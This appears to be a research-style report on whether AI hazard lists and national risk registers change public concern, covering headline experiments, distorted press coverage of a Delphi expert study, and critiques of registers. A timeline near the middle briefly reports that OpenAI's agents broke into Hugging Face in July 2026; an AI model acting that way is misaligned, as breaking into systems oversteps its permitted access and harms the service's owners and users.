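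The second version corrects these faults but is more than twice as long, and people who pass it on will shorten it. A newspaper might keep only "AI" and "200 people could die", so the first sentence includes the probability. The second version also states the limits of the advice, because people who later discover that three days' water could not last for months may distrust the next warning. Nobody has tested the two versions against each other, so their effects are predictions from research on other subjects.

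Loss of control would be much harder to describe in the second form. The British government has published no likelihood for it, and no household supplies would help keep an AI system under control. Officials could instead name the body responsible, explain what it requires of developers, and tell readers how to report an incident or respond to a consultation. It is uncertain whether readers would feel these actions make a difference, because most of the fear experiments dealt with dangers such as smoking and disease, which people can reduce by changing their own behaviour.

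## Whether AI risk messages and lists change public concern

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people read a national risk register or a full list of AI hazards and then report how worried they are about AI. Three studies come close. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) randomly assigned people to five groups, four of which read cards about individual AI risks before watching a simulated chatbot answer health questions. The experiment can show whether a short list affects people's trust in a chatbot's health advice, but not whether it affects their concern about AI in general.

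*Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) compared two ways of displaying information about facial recognition, an interactive atlas and an ordinary dashboard. Participants wrote an email to regulators before and after using one of the two. Both groups saw a catalogue, so any difference between them would reflect its design. In *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), people rated their concern about 12 named AI risks and judged ten uses of AI whose risks the researchers did not name. The study measured concern but had no comparison group that did not see the list.

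A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to read either the British government's four-page entry on AI or an entry of the same length on an unrelated risk, then ask both groups about AI that day and again a month later. Until somebody does this, the best evidence comes from experiments with headlines and articles.

### Headlines about extinction

Critics often argue that warnings about human extinction distract people from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first took place in February 2024 with 3,000 Americans, the second in May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third in June with 4,800 Americans.

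Some participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential risks from AI. Others saw five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics.

The table gives the change in average ratings among people who saw the existential headlines:

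| What people rated | Scale | First test | June test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 (February) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all 69 were false, about three would still pass the usual 5% test by chance, so the researchers adjusted their results for the number of tests. After that, only three of the eight changes in the table are statistically significant: both in the first row and the February result in the second. The headlines therefore made people slightly more inclined to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points, or 7% of the scale's range. In June, the same judgement measured on a ten-point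 scale rose by 0.31 points, which was no longer significant after adjustment.

The fall of 0.42 in the last row is the only result that looks like distraction, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. In June the rating rose slightly. The 95% interval for the June result, calculated from the published p-value, runs from about −0.2 to +0.4, which fits poorly with a fall as large as the one in May. However, half the participants in May were British and everyone in June was American, so the third experiment cannot rule out some distraction in Britain.

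In the June experiment, people rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it. This was true whichever headlines they had seen. They thought the two kinds of harm would have about the same impact if either happened.

Unlike these headlines, a hazard list puts both kinds of harm on the same page. A reader who sees biased hiring software listed next to engineered pandemics might dismiss the software as trivial, but the experiments could not detect this because no group saw both kinds of harm together.

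These findings also concern individuals, who can worry about two things at once, and may not apply to governments, which have to divide limited budgets. Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, which leaves room for cases where it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people describe AI in human terms, notes that the result does not show what happens to research funding and regulators' attention. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* suggests that policymakers favour some hazards, responding quickly to cyber security and much less urgently to fairness or lost jobs. If so, the cause may be a recent security scare and have little to do with talk of extinction.

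### Longer texts and a public talk

People may respond more strongly to a text that takes half an hour to read. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms from AI. Afterwards, the participants viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less confidence in safety testing.

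The researchers measured the strength of this evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if opinions changed as if they stayed the same. The factor was about 147,000 for opinions about AI's effect on society and 37 for opinions about safety testing. Chance is a poor explanation for these results, but Bayes factors do not measure how much opinions changed. The result for loss of human control was inconclusive, although the articles were about catastrophe. Views on whether AI would replace human workers apparently stayed much the same.

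This part of the study had no control group, so some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Everyone also answered one set of questions about safety testing before the reading and a different set after it, so some of the fall in confidence could come from the second set of questions. The result for AI's effect on society is more convincing because it came from a single question.

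In their main experiment, Hou and colleagues compared descriptions of AI in human terms, such as "how they think", with plainer ones, such as "the mechanisms behind them". The 718 participants gave much the same answers whichever version they read. This suggests that which hazards a list includes matters more than whether an entry describes a system as pursuing its own goals, at least for someone who reads it once.

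*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a larger change among people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard University. Their median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70%. People who already knew the subject well changed their estimates less.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject, and there was no comparison group. A median can also move a long way when few people change their minds. Suppose five people answer 20%, 45%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the person who answered 50% then changes to 75%. The median rises from 50% to 70%, even though only one person changed their answer.

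Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce a lasting public movement, and that messages about lost jobs, relationships and mental health raise concern more. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that the results support this view. They work for campaign and communications organisations, so an independent repeat would be valuable. Their argument is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's findings, because people can come to think a catastrophe is more likely without doing anything about it.

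### Why surveys cannot isolate the effect of a list

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, regularly asks US adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The share who were more concerned rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and was still 50% in June 2025. ChatGPT had come out shortly before the rise, and in May 2023 leading AI scientists and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The MIT repository opened a year after the rise, and no similar rise followed. This timing is not enough to establish whether ChatGPT raised concern or whether the repository affected it. Concern might have fallen without the repository and other lists, or the lists might have changed which harms people worried about without changing the overall level of concern.

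The events of 2026 are even harder to separate. The British government's survey of risk perception ended in May, just before a crowded few months:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 3–5 June | Two universities announce the results of the Delphi study |
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face |
| 14 July | The UK publishes its new National Risk Register |
| 27–29 July | News sites report the Delphi results |
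| September | An Anthropic researcher warns that AI could kill everyone |
| 22 October | The "Be Ready" campaign begins |

The September warning could easily be confused with the Delphi results because both include the figure of 10%. According to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, the researcher spoke after a colleague resigned over similar concerns. If the British survey finds more worry about AI in 2027, the cause could be any of these events, a minister's speech, or people's own experience of AI at work.

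Lists and news also influence each other. In July, Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the Delphi results and immediately mentioned the break-in at Hugging Face, so readers learned about both together. Governments also add entries to their registers after attacks and other failures. Concern may therefore rise after a new edition because of the same events that led officials to revise the register.

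Few people read a register, so its direct effect on a national survey would probably be too small to detect. If 5% of adults read one, and the share of those readers who are worried about AI rose by ten percentage points, the national figure would rise by half a point. The margin of error for a change between two surveys is about 1.4 points, even with 10,000 people in each. Researchers could get round the low readership and the margin of error by interviewing the same people twice and sending the register to a randomly chosen half of them between interviews.

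### How "18 of 24" reached the public

Most people who encounter a catalogue do so through someone else's summary. For example, within two months, short news stories were reporting the main result of a long Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Experts in the study gave 18 of 24 categories of harm at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody adds new measures against AI risks.

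This result comes with three caveats. A loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies, the 18 probabilities cannot be added together, and the experts on the panel may be more worried than their colleagues or than skilled forecasters. The paper's abstract mentions the financial threshold but not the other two caveats. The warning against adding the probabilities is in a footnote, and the doubts about the panel are in the limitations section.

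MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release of 3 June, restored the warning that the figures should not be combined but left out the doubts about the panel. It also described the first scenario as "without mitigation", which readers could easily take to mean no safeguards at all. The experts had assumed that existing safeguards would continue and that nobody would add new ones.

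The University of Queensland published *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) two days later. In it, Michael Noetel, one of the study's lead researchers, said the experts saw at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes "from AI", which replaced 18 separate estimates with one. This is arithmetically defensible, because if dangerous capabilities alone have a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of some catastrophe must be at least that high. But readers would naturally take 10% as the panel's overall estimate, and the panel never gave one.

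The announcement also described the scenario as one in which "no action is taken". Somebody then shared the University of Queensland page on a technology forum under a new title, warning of catastrophe "if no action is taken within five years". This turned the period in which a catastrophe might happen into a deadline for preventing one. The post attracted only two votes and no comments, so the mistake probably misled very few people.

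In MIT's own magazine, Burnham was more careful. *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* quotes the researcher Peter Slattery as saying "we're not saying these things are definitely going to happen".

Axios began with a "one-in-five chance" that AI would acquire dangerous weapons-related abilities or do enough damage to kill millions of people. It gave the financial threshold only further down, so a reader who stopped after the first sentence would have thought the figure was only about deaths. Axios also listed the five most severe risks and said their chances stayed above 10% even with mitigations. This is true of only three. The estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%, and the estimate for false information also fell below 10%.

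The oddest change was in a 29 July headline in International Business Times, *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026), which continues "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities". The headline turns the average probability of a catastrophe into a share of scientists and leaves out the catastrophe. It implies that four in five experts doubt that AI could ever develop such capabilities, which makes the panel look much less worried than it was. The article itself correctly describes a 20% chance of catastrophe.

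Other outlets made the numbers seem firmer than they are. TechTarget wrote that the survey "puts hard numbers behind a warning", but the researchers describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe. NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030* calls dangerous capabilities the single biggest threat, although the estimate is only half a point above the one for weapons and cyberattacks and the intervals overlap almost completely. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, in the Australian trade publication IDM, begins with a "very real risk" of an international catastrophe. For context, it also cites a forecasting tournament that put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at about 3%.

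PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported more of the limitations than either university did. Near the end of a long article, it noted that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually alarmed and that the intervals are wide.

The table shows which points survived in seven of these texts:

| Text | Financial losses can count as a catastrophe | The probabilities should not be combined | The experts may be too worried |
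|---|---|---|---|
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | yes | yes | yes |
| MIT Sloan | yes | yes | no |
| University of Queensland | yes | no | no |
| Burnham | yes | no | no |
| Axios | yes | no | no |
| IDM | yes | no | no |
| PPC Land | yes | no | yes |

Journalists are therefore responsible for only some of the omissions. Both universities had dropped the doubts about the panel by 5 June, so a reporter who relied on their announcements had no reason to look for them. The researchers could have prevented much of this by adding one sentence to the abstract: "These are averages of specialists' opinions, which may be too high, and they cannot be added together."

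Nobody has measured how these articles affected their readers. The error in the Axios opening makes it more frightening than the paper, while the error in the International Business Times headline makes it less frightening.

### Whether experts and the public fear different things

In the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, the public's most pressing worries were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The Delphi panel's most common top concerns were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%), followed by dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Both groups worry about false information, but the public otherwise seems more concerned about everyday harm, and the experts about attacks and concentrated power.

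PPC Land obscured this difference by reporting that fraud and scams were the experts' top concern, at 27%. That figure was for weapons and cyberattacks, so the error makes the experts' fears look more ordinary than they are.

The experts did not agree on a single greatest fear either. Just over a quarter chose weapons and cyberattacks. That is about twice the 12.5% that each of the 24 categories would have received if every expert had chosen the maximum of three and the choices had been spread evenly.

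Some of the gap between the two groups comes from differences in what they were asked. Hoes and Gilardi asked people to rate how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was, and how much it would matter, while the experts picked the categories that concerned them most. Someone can think that biased decisions are far more likely than a biological attack and still be more concerned about the attack. The two groups may not disagree about likelihood at all. The experts put the chance of avoiding a catastrophe at nearly 80%, even for dangerous capabilities.

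Overreliance on AI ranked twelve places higher when the experts were asked about their top concerns than when they were asked about severity. If a different question can move a hazard that far within one panel, a similar gap between the panel and the public is weak evidence that the two groups see the danger differently.

Hoes and Gilardi's participants also answered earlier, in the first half of 2024. The panel answered between September and November 2025, when AI systems were much more capable. The categories differ too. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers both a criminal with cheap hacking software and a state with biological weapons, so an expert who chose it may have been thinking of a fairly ordinary crime.

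In 2024, at least, people in these experiments already considered present harms more likely than science-fiction disasters. This gives some reason to doubt that the public is preoccupied with such disasters and needs experts to direct its attention to present harms. Comparing the two groups' rankings cannot show which group is right, because neither ranking measures how much damage AI will do.

A fair comparison would give both groups the same 24 categories, definitions and questions in the same month. Noetel is well placed to do this. According to the University of Queensland page *Associate Professor Michael Noetel*, his team also runs the Survey of AI Risk, the largest study of how Australians perceive AI.

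## Whether registers make insecurity seem permanent

Experiments on AI headlines and articles mostly measure what people think soon after reading. But governments keep renewing national registers for years, so critics worry that readers will gradually come to see insecurity as their country's normal condition.

### Hagmann and Dunn Cavelty's argument

Two security scholars, Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty (2012), in *National risk registers*, made this charge against the registers of Britain, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Their argument has three premises:

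1. *Registers present danger as objective expert knowledge.* Officials and scientists decide what threatens the country and publish the result as a finding. Readers who would happily dispute a minister's opinion may feel unqualified to dispute a chart.
2. *The risk formula makes political choices look like calculation.* Somebody has to decide which harms count, how much weight each gets and how many years to look ahead. These choices are hard to see once officials have turned them into a likelihood and an impact.
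3. *Broad risk themes avoid saying who is being protected.* A heading such as "disease" or "infrastructure" implies a danger to the whole nation. It does not tell readers who would suffer most or whose safety officials put first.

Hagmann and Dunn Cavelty conclude that registers depoliticise security, taking it out of ordinary political argument, and make insecurity seem permanent and inevitable. They complain that experts and officials demand protection "on behalf of the civil population, but not by the civil population", as quoted by Kristoffer Lidén of the Peace Research Institute Oslo in a blog post, *National Risk Assessments* (2021).

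The British scales illustrate the premise about calculation. In the 2025 edition, 100 deaths and a loss of £500 million both score three for impact, so whoever wrote the scale treated them as equally bad. This judgement attracts little notice in a table, though a minister who stated it in Parliament would have to defend it.

Hagmann and Dunn Cavelty base their argument on the three countries' registers and the methods behind them. They did not measure how any audience responded, so their evidence supports their claims about the documents much better than their claims about how people come to see insecurity.

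The three premises also aren't enough to support the conclusion about permanence. Around 1999, a government could have published an expert score for the millennium computer bug that hid many political choices, and people would still have known that the danger had an end date. The argument needs a further premise, that a register never runs out of entries. This fairly describes Britain's register, whose 2026 edition dropped one entry on Russian gas and added at least seven others. Whether readers conclude that they will never be safe is a separate psychological question.

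### Swiss bunkers

Buildings, like lists, can keep a danger in people's minds. In *From preparedness to risk*, Deville and Guggenheim (2017) compare civil defence in Britain and Switzerland and argue that preparations can themselves produce risks and make them last. In 1949, Swiss planners called for a nuclear shelter in every new house. The country now has about 2,300 large public shelters and 360,000 mostly small private ones, with space for around 95% of the population. A family with a blast-proof cellar is reminded of nuclear war every day, whether or not the government publishes a register.

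This history partly contradicts the claim that registers make danger look permanent. During the Cold War, both governments planned for nuclear war and almost nothing else, although floods killed hundreds of people in England in 1953 and a collapsing glacier killed 88 at a Swiss dam site in 1965. Officials did not systematically compare different kinds of danger until the last decades of the century. When the Swiss did so, the comparison seemed to show that the bunkers were unnecessary, which weakened the case for treating nuclear war as a permanent danger.

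The British case gives more support to Hagmann and Dunn Cavelty's argument. Deville and Guggenheim describe how comparing nuclear war with other hazards came to look like an attempt to make civil defence acceptable to anti-nuclear campaigners. A method that sounds neutral thus had a political use. But people noticed this use and objected to it, so the method did not end the argument.

### Lidén's two tests

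Lidén's later paper, *A better foundation for national security* (2022), proposes two criteria that a national assessment would need to meet before a government could reasonably base its security policy on it. *Epistemic reliability* means that the assessment is a good guide to the dangers a country faces. *Political representation* means that it reflects the values and priorities of the people it is supposed to protect. Lidén applied both criteria to the national assessments of Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Iceland.

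*Nordic Noir*, a related blog post by Lidén (2021), describes the five documents in detail. Their record on reliability is mixed. Sweden, Denmark and Norway had each put a pandemic at the top of their lists before Covid-19, while politicians and the public were concentrating on terrorism. However, all of them had planned for influenza, and none foresaw lockdowns. Finland considered a pandemic less serious than a terrorist attack. Norway and Denmark rated a nuclear accident at least as severe as Sweden and Finland did, although only Sweden and Finland have nuclear power stations. This may be reasonable, since fallout crosses borders, but some of the differences could come from the methods.

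Representation is a problem because the assessments leave out heart disease, cancer and road accidents. These harm far more people than most of the listed disasters, but they happen every day and need no emergency response. The Nordic assessments also largely exclude harm abroad and anything that would take more than five years to develop. Norway requires that the conditions for an event already exist, so that it could happen tomorrow. A citizen who cares most about climate change or poverty will find little about either.

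The Nordic documents do list what is to be protected, which partly answers the premise about broad themes. Sweden's list includes life and health, the economy, the environment, democracy, human rights and national sovereignty. But these values apply to the whole country, so the list does not show whether, for example, pensioners or rural towns would bear most of the harm.

Lidén thinks the selection rules give a "disproportionately bleak impression" of some of the safest countries in the world. The style adds to this impression. A Swedish scenario opens with a nuclear accident on a freezing February morning, and a Norwegian one follows a boy into the school where he is about to shoot his classmates. Lidén compares the assessments to Scandinavian crime fiction. Every scenario may be realistic, but a document that lists only possible disasters cannot show that a country has become safer over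 the past fifty years. A page of long-term trends at the front would help.

Lidén is less critical than Hagmann and Dunn Cavelty. He thinks the assessments convincingly correct what politicians and civil society believe about risk, but are not reliable or representative enough to set the priorities of security policy as a whole. A government could accept this and keep publishing its register, as long as ministers did not treat the ranking as a decision. Other readers may not share Lidén's bleak impression, however.

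### The case for publishing

Publishing a register lets outsiders object to it. The UK Government describes its 2026 register as "transparent by default", and Norway's 2019 assessment states that its analyses may provoke opposing views as well as support. In *The Use of Expert Knowledge in the Danish National Risk Profile*, Taarup (2025) questions how well such reports convey the strength of the knowledge behind expert opinions. In Britain, Suzanne Raine used the published register to argue that half of it was missing. These objections count against the claim that registers shut down debate, but nearly all of them come from experts, so they do less to answer the complaint about who speaks for the population.

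A government that published nothing would still have to choose hazards, weigh harms and decide whom to protect, but it would face fewer objections. For example, outsiders cannot criticise how the British science department's AI Risk Register defines loss of control, because the register is unpublished. This is a strong argument against having fewer registers, but it does not answer critics who want better ones. *National Risk Assessments and the Politics of Public Risk Communication* (Lidén, 2017), an earlier policy brief, raises ethical questions for officials who publish assessments and proposes a framework for a new Norwegian website on risk.

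An assessment can also create political responsibility where there was none, so the public knows whom to blame. The Tony Blair Institute's *Forewarned is forearmed* reports that an assessment in an Eastern European country revealed risks with no clear owner, and that political leaders then assigned owners. The institute promotes such assessments, so it has an interest in telling success stories, but the example is plausible.

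Some dangers, such as storms and new infections, will recur whatever a government does, and a register that made them look temporary would be wrong. The criticism is strongest against a list that presents a flood and a badly regulated product in the same way, as if people could only prepare for them.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The phrase "make insecurity seem permanent" can mean that people become more afraid, that they stop noticing warnings, or that they accept the danger as normal. These claims predict different things:

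| Claim | What surveys should find after years of warnings |
|---|---|
| More fear | People worry more and think disasters more likely |
| Warning fatigue | Fewer people notice warnings or act on them |
| Normalisation | People know about the danger but no longer expect anybody to remove it |

If critics merge the three, no change in worry can prove them wrong, because they can say the register has frightened people when worry rises and made them numb when it falls.

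#### Do people become more afraid?

*New Times* (2023), an essay in the New Statesman, claims that constantly assessing and managing risk leads to "a perpetual sense of insecurity". It contrasts this with an older Islamic idea of risk, which carried an assurance that God would sustain his creation. This historical contrast cannot show how a government document affects its readers.

Two large British surveys allow a rough check. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2025* questioned 10,536 adults in March and April 2025. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) questioned 10,791 a year later. The table shows how many thought each event likely or very likely to affect their area within two years:

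| Event | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| War | 19% | 28% |
| Terrorist attack | 20% | 25% |
| Cyber attack on critical infrastructure | 39% | 42% |
| Flooding that might force people to leave home | 32% | 32% |
| Extreme cold | 48% | 46% |
| Severe storm | 55% | 51% |

Both surveys took place between the January 2025 and July 2026 editions of the register. Expectations of war rose by nine points from one survey to the next, while expectations of storms fell. News about wars and attacks is a more obvious explanation than a register that had not changed. Living with a register for almost two decades could still have had a slow effect, but there is no similar survey from before 2008 to check this against.

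Public fears also differ from the register's ratings. In *National resilience*, the research company Verian reports that 43% of people think a military conflict, such as an attack on a NATO ally, is likely within two years. Only 20% expect another major health crisis within five years. Yet the 2025 register rated a health crisis at least as likely as the other non-military crises in the comparison. If the register strongly influenced public fears, they would probably match its ratings more closely.

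In the 2026 survey, 19% of respondents said they had not prepared further because thinking about emergencies was stressful or worrying, while 29% blamed a lack of money. But information can also calm people. *Terrorism in Australia* cites evidence that telling people about the risks before an attack reduces some of the changes they make to their behaviour afterwards.

#### Do people stop noticing?

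The United States in effect tested permanent warning for nine years. In March 2002, six months after the attacks of 11 September, the White House introduced a five-colour scale of terrorism risk, from green for "low" to red for "severe". *Color Bind* (Shapiro and Cohen, 2007) found that by the middle of 2007 the level had never fallen below yellow, or "elevated", and had risen to orange eight times.

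Americans noticed the colours but did little about them. In March 2003, 73% could correctly name the current level. In polls from around that time, 57% thought the system gave useful information and only 9% had changed their daily routines. The system was only about a year old, so years of repetition can't explain the lack of response. The colours also came with no instructions for the public. The designers had expected government agencies to set measures for each level, but the agencies never did.

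Fatigue is more plausible among local officials, who had to pay for extra security. Police in Phoenix, Arizona, worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but took no comparable measures during later ones. Utah raised its own alert level the first time and then stopped following the national level.

Shapiro and Cohen think the system failed mainly because of distrust. In February 2003, the government lowered the threat level from orange to yellow so that it could raise the level again when the war in Iraq began. By August 2004, 40% of Americans believed that politics wholly or partly explained the increases in the threat level. They had some reason to be suspicious, since President Bush's approval rating tended to rise by nearly three points after major terrorism warnings. At a March 2004 hearing, recorded in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Homeland Security Advisory System*,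 the chairman complained that the system was losing "both its credibility and its audience".

The government dropped the colour-coded alerts in 2011. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Homeland Security scrapping color-coded alert system* (2011), the level had not changed since 2006, and studies had found that the public paid little attention to the warnings. Written alerts about particular threats replaced them. Grossman (2015) reported in a Stanford thesis that the new system had never issued an alert, so it could hardly have caused warning fatigue, but it had not informed the public of any threats either.

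Tornado warnings are a better test of repetition, because people soon learn whether the tornado came. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. But when Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, those who believed there were many false alarms were more likely to say they took shelter. Residents' beliefs about the number of false alarms were also unrelated to the actual number in their county. Deaths are stronger evidence than people's own accounts of what they do, so false alarms seem likely to make people respond less, but how much less is uncertain.

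A register also differs from a siren, which signals that people should act immediately. Most register entries pass without a disaster even if the estimates are correct, but readers may still count them as false alarms. An experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, suggests that stating probabilities helps. People followed advice about icy roads more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast included the chance of freezing.

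The British surveys contain one possible sign of fatigue. Among people who remembered seeing advice on emergencies and where they had seen it, the share who acted on it fell from 63% in 2025 to 56% in 2026. But the share of adults who remembered seeing such advice rose from 19% to 23%. Multiplying the figures gives the share of all adults who acted, about 12% in 2025 and 13% in 2026. The advice may have reached more people who had little interest in it.

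#### Do people accept the danger as normal?

The clearest evidence of normalisation comes from countries under attack. *Perception of the threat of War in Israel* reports that the threat of war intruded less on Israelis' thoughts than it had in 2005, and that fewer Israelis considered war likely. Israelis still expected terrible consequences if war came. The study suggests people had grown used to the threat of rockets and missiles, possibly because the Iron Dome defence system reassured them. In several conflicts in Gaza, civilians were killed or injured because they ignored safety instructions.

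Something similar may have happened in Ukraine. *Resilience and Adaptation Among Ukrainians Across Two Cross‐Sectional Measurements Amid Prolonged Conflict* found a lower sense of danger in 2023 than in 2022, although attacks continued. Hope also fell, which suggests that people were less frightened but did not expect things to improve. The two samples contained different people and differed in other ways, so the results do not prove that anyone's attitude changed.

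People can therefore come to treat a serious danger as routine, and their fear tends to fall when they do. But Israelis and Ukrainians had experienced attacks, missile defences and air-raid warnings. Their reactions are weak evidence that a document most people never open has the same effect.

Worry can also fade while behaviour stays changed, so a survey that measures only worry can miss a lasting effect. *Perceived coping & concern predict terrorism preparedness in Australia* reports that distress usually declines in the months after an attack, but some people keep avoiding trains or planes. Americans flew less for up to two years after September 2001, and the switch to other transport caused an estimated 1,500 extra road deaths in the first year.

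Most people in Britain still look to the state to prepare for emergencies. In the 2026 survey, 82% wanted the UK government to bear all or a large part of the responsibility for preparing their area, and 31% said the same of themselves. The government figure was 86% a year earlier, but the 2026 question listed fewer organisations, which may have affected the answers. The share who thought the country was not prepared at all rose from 20% to 24%.

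These answers suggest dissatisfaction more than acceptance. In a separate Young Foundation survey, reported in Civil Service World's *Survey shows low public confidence in government's crisis capabilities*, only 36% expected government support after a crisis such as a flood or a terrorist attack, and about half would not trust the government to be open about what it was doing. People can demand protection and still doubt that they will get it. If they stopped demanding it, that would be much better evidence for Hagmann and Dunn Cavelty's argument, but showing this would require asking the same question over many years.

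### How far the argument applies to AI

No prominent critic seems to have made this argument directly about lists of AI hazards. *Riskification and the production of threat* (Aanonsen and Knudsen, 2025) makes the related argument that insecurity is "co-produced" with the tools for assessing it. It compares an American system for detecting intrusions into government networks with parts of Prevent, a British counter-terrorism programme. These programmes pick out suspicious people or computer activity, so the conclusion may not hold for a catalogue that the public can read and dispute.

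The premise about calculation fits the Delphi study's percentages, but not the unscored MIT repository or the *International AI Safety Report*. The premise about who is protected fits many AI lists quite well. Slattery and colleagues observe that most existing classifications of AI risk describe harms but do little to explain them. An entry that says "AI may increase inequality" does not identify which company would cause the harm or which group would suffer it.

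AI entries also change much faster than entries on floods. This should make the dangers look less permanent, because a reader who sees a new description every few months will find it hard to believe that the problem will never change. But frequent revision can also confuse and tire people. *Public perceptions of non-adherence to pandemic protection measures by self and others* describes British interviews in which people said that constant announcements and changing rules about Covid-19 had this effect on them. The public has to do much less in response to AI lists, so any fatigue would probably be greatest among the companies and officials who have to follow every update.

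Slattery and colleagues found that few classifications of AI risk explain how their compilers will revise them. The MIT repository records what authors have written, so its entries on a problem would remain even if developers solved it. A reader who took the growing total as a measure of danger would never see progress. Compilers could show progress by marking hazards that developers have reduced and stating what evidence would justify removing an entry.

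The biggest difference between AI and most entries in a national register is that an identifiable industry creates the hazard. Companies decide to train and release AI models, and legislators decide what to allow. If a list leads people to think of AI danger as a natural hazard, like a storm, it hides these decisions. The criticism that registers depoliticise hazards is therefore more serious for AI than for most other entries.

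Comparing two official lists shows that a register need not make insecurity seem permanent. Britain's published entry treats AI as a chronic risk and doesn't name anyone responsible for it, so a reader could reasonably conclude that the country has to live with the risk. Readers of the EU code learn that particular companies have to act, because each developer who signs is responsible for the risks from its own models.

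Some AI hazards will still last. Anyone who has downloaded an openly released model can keep using it after its developer withdraws it, and one country's ban does not apply in another. An accurate register would separate these hazards from those that a company could end by changing or withdrawing a product. Researchers could test whether this distinction affects readers by showing people the same entry with and without the name of whoever could stop the harm, then asking how worried they are and whether they think anyone should be made to act.
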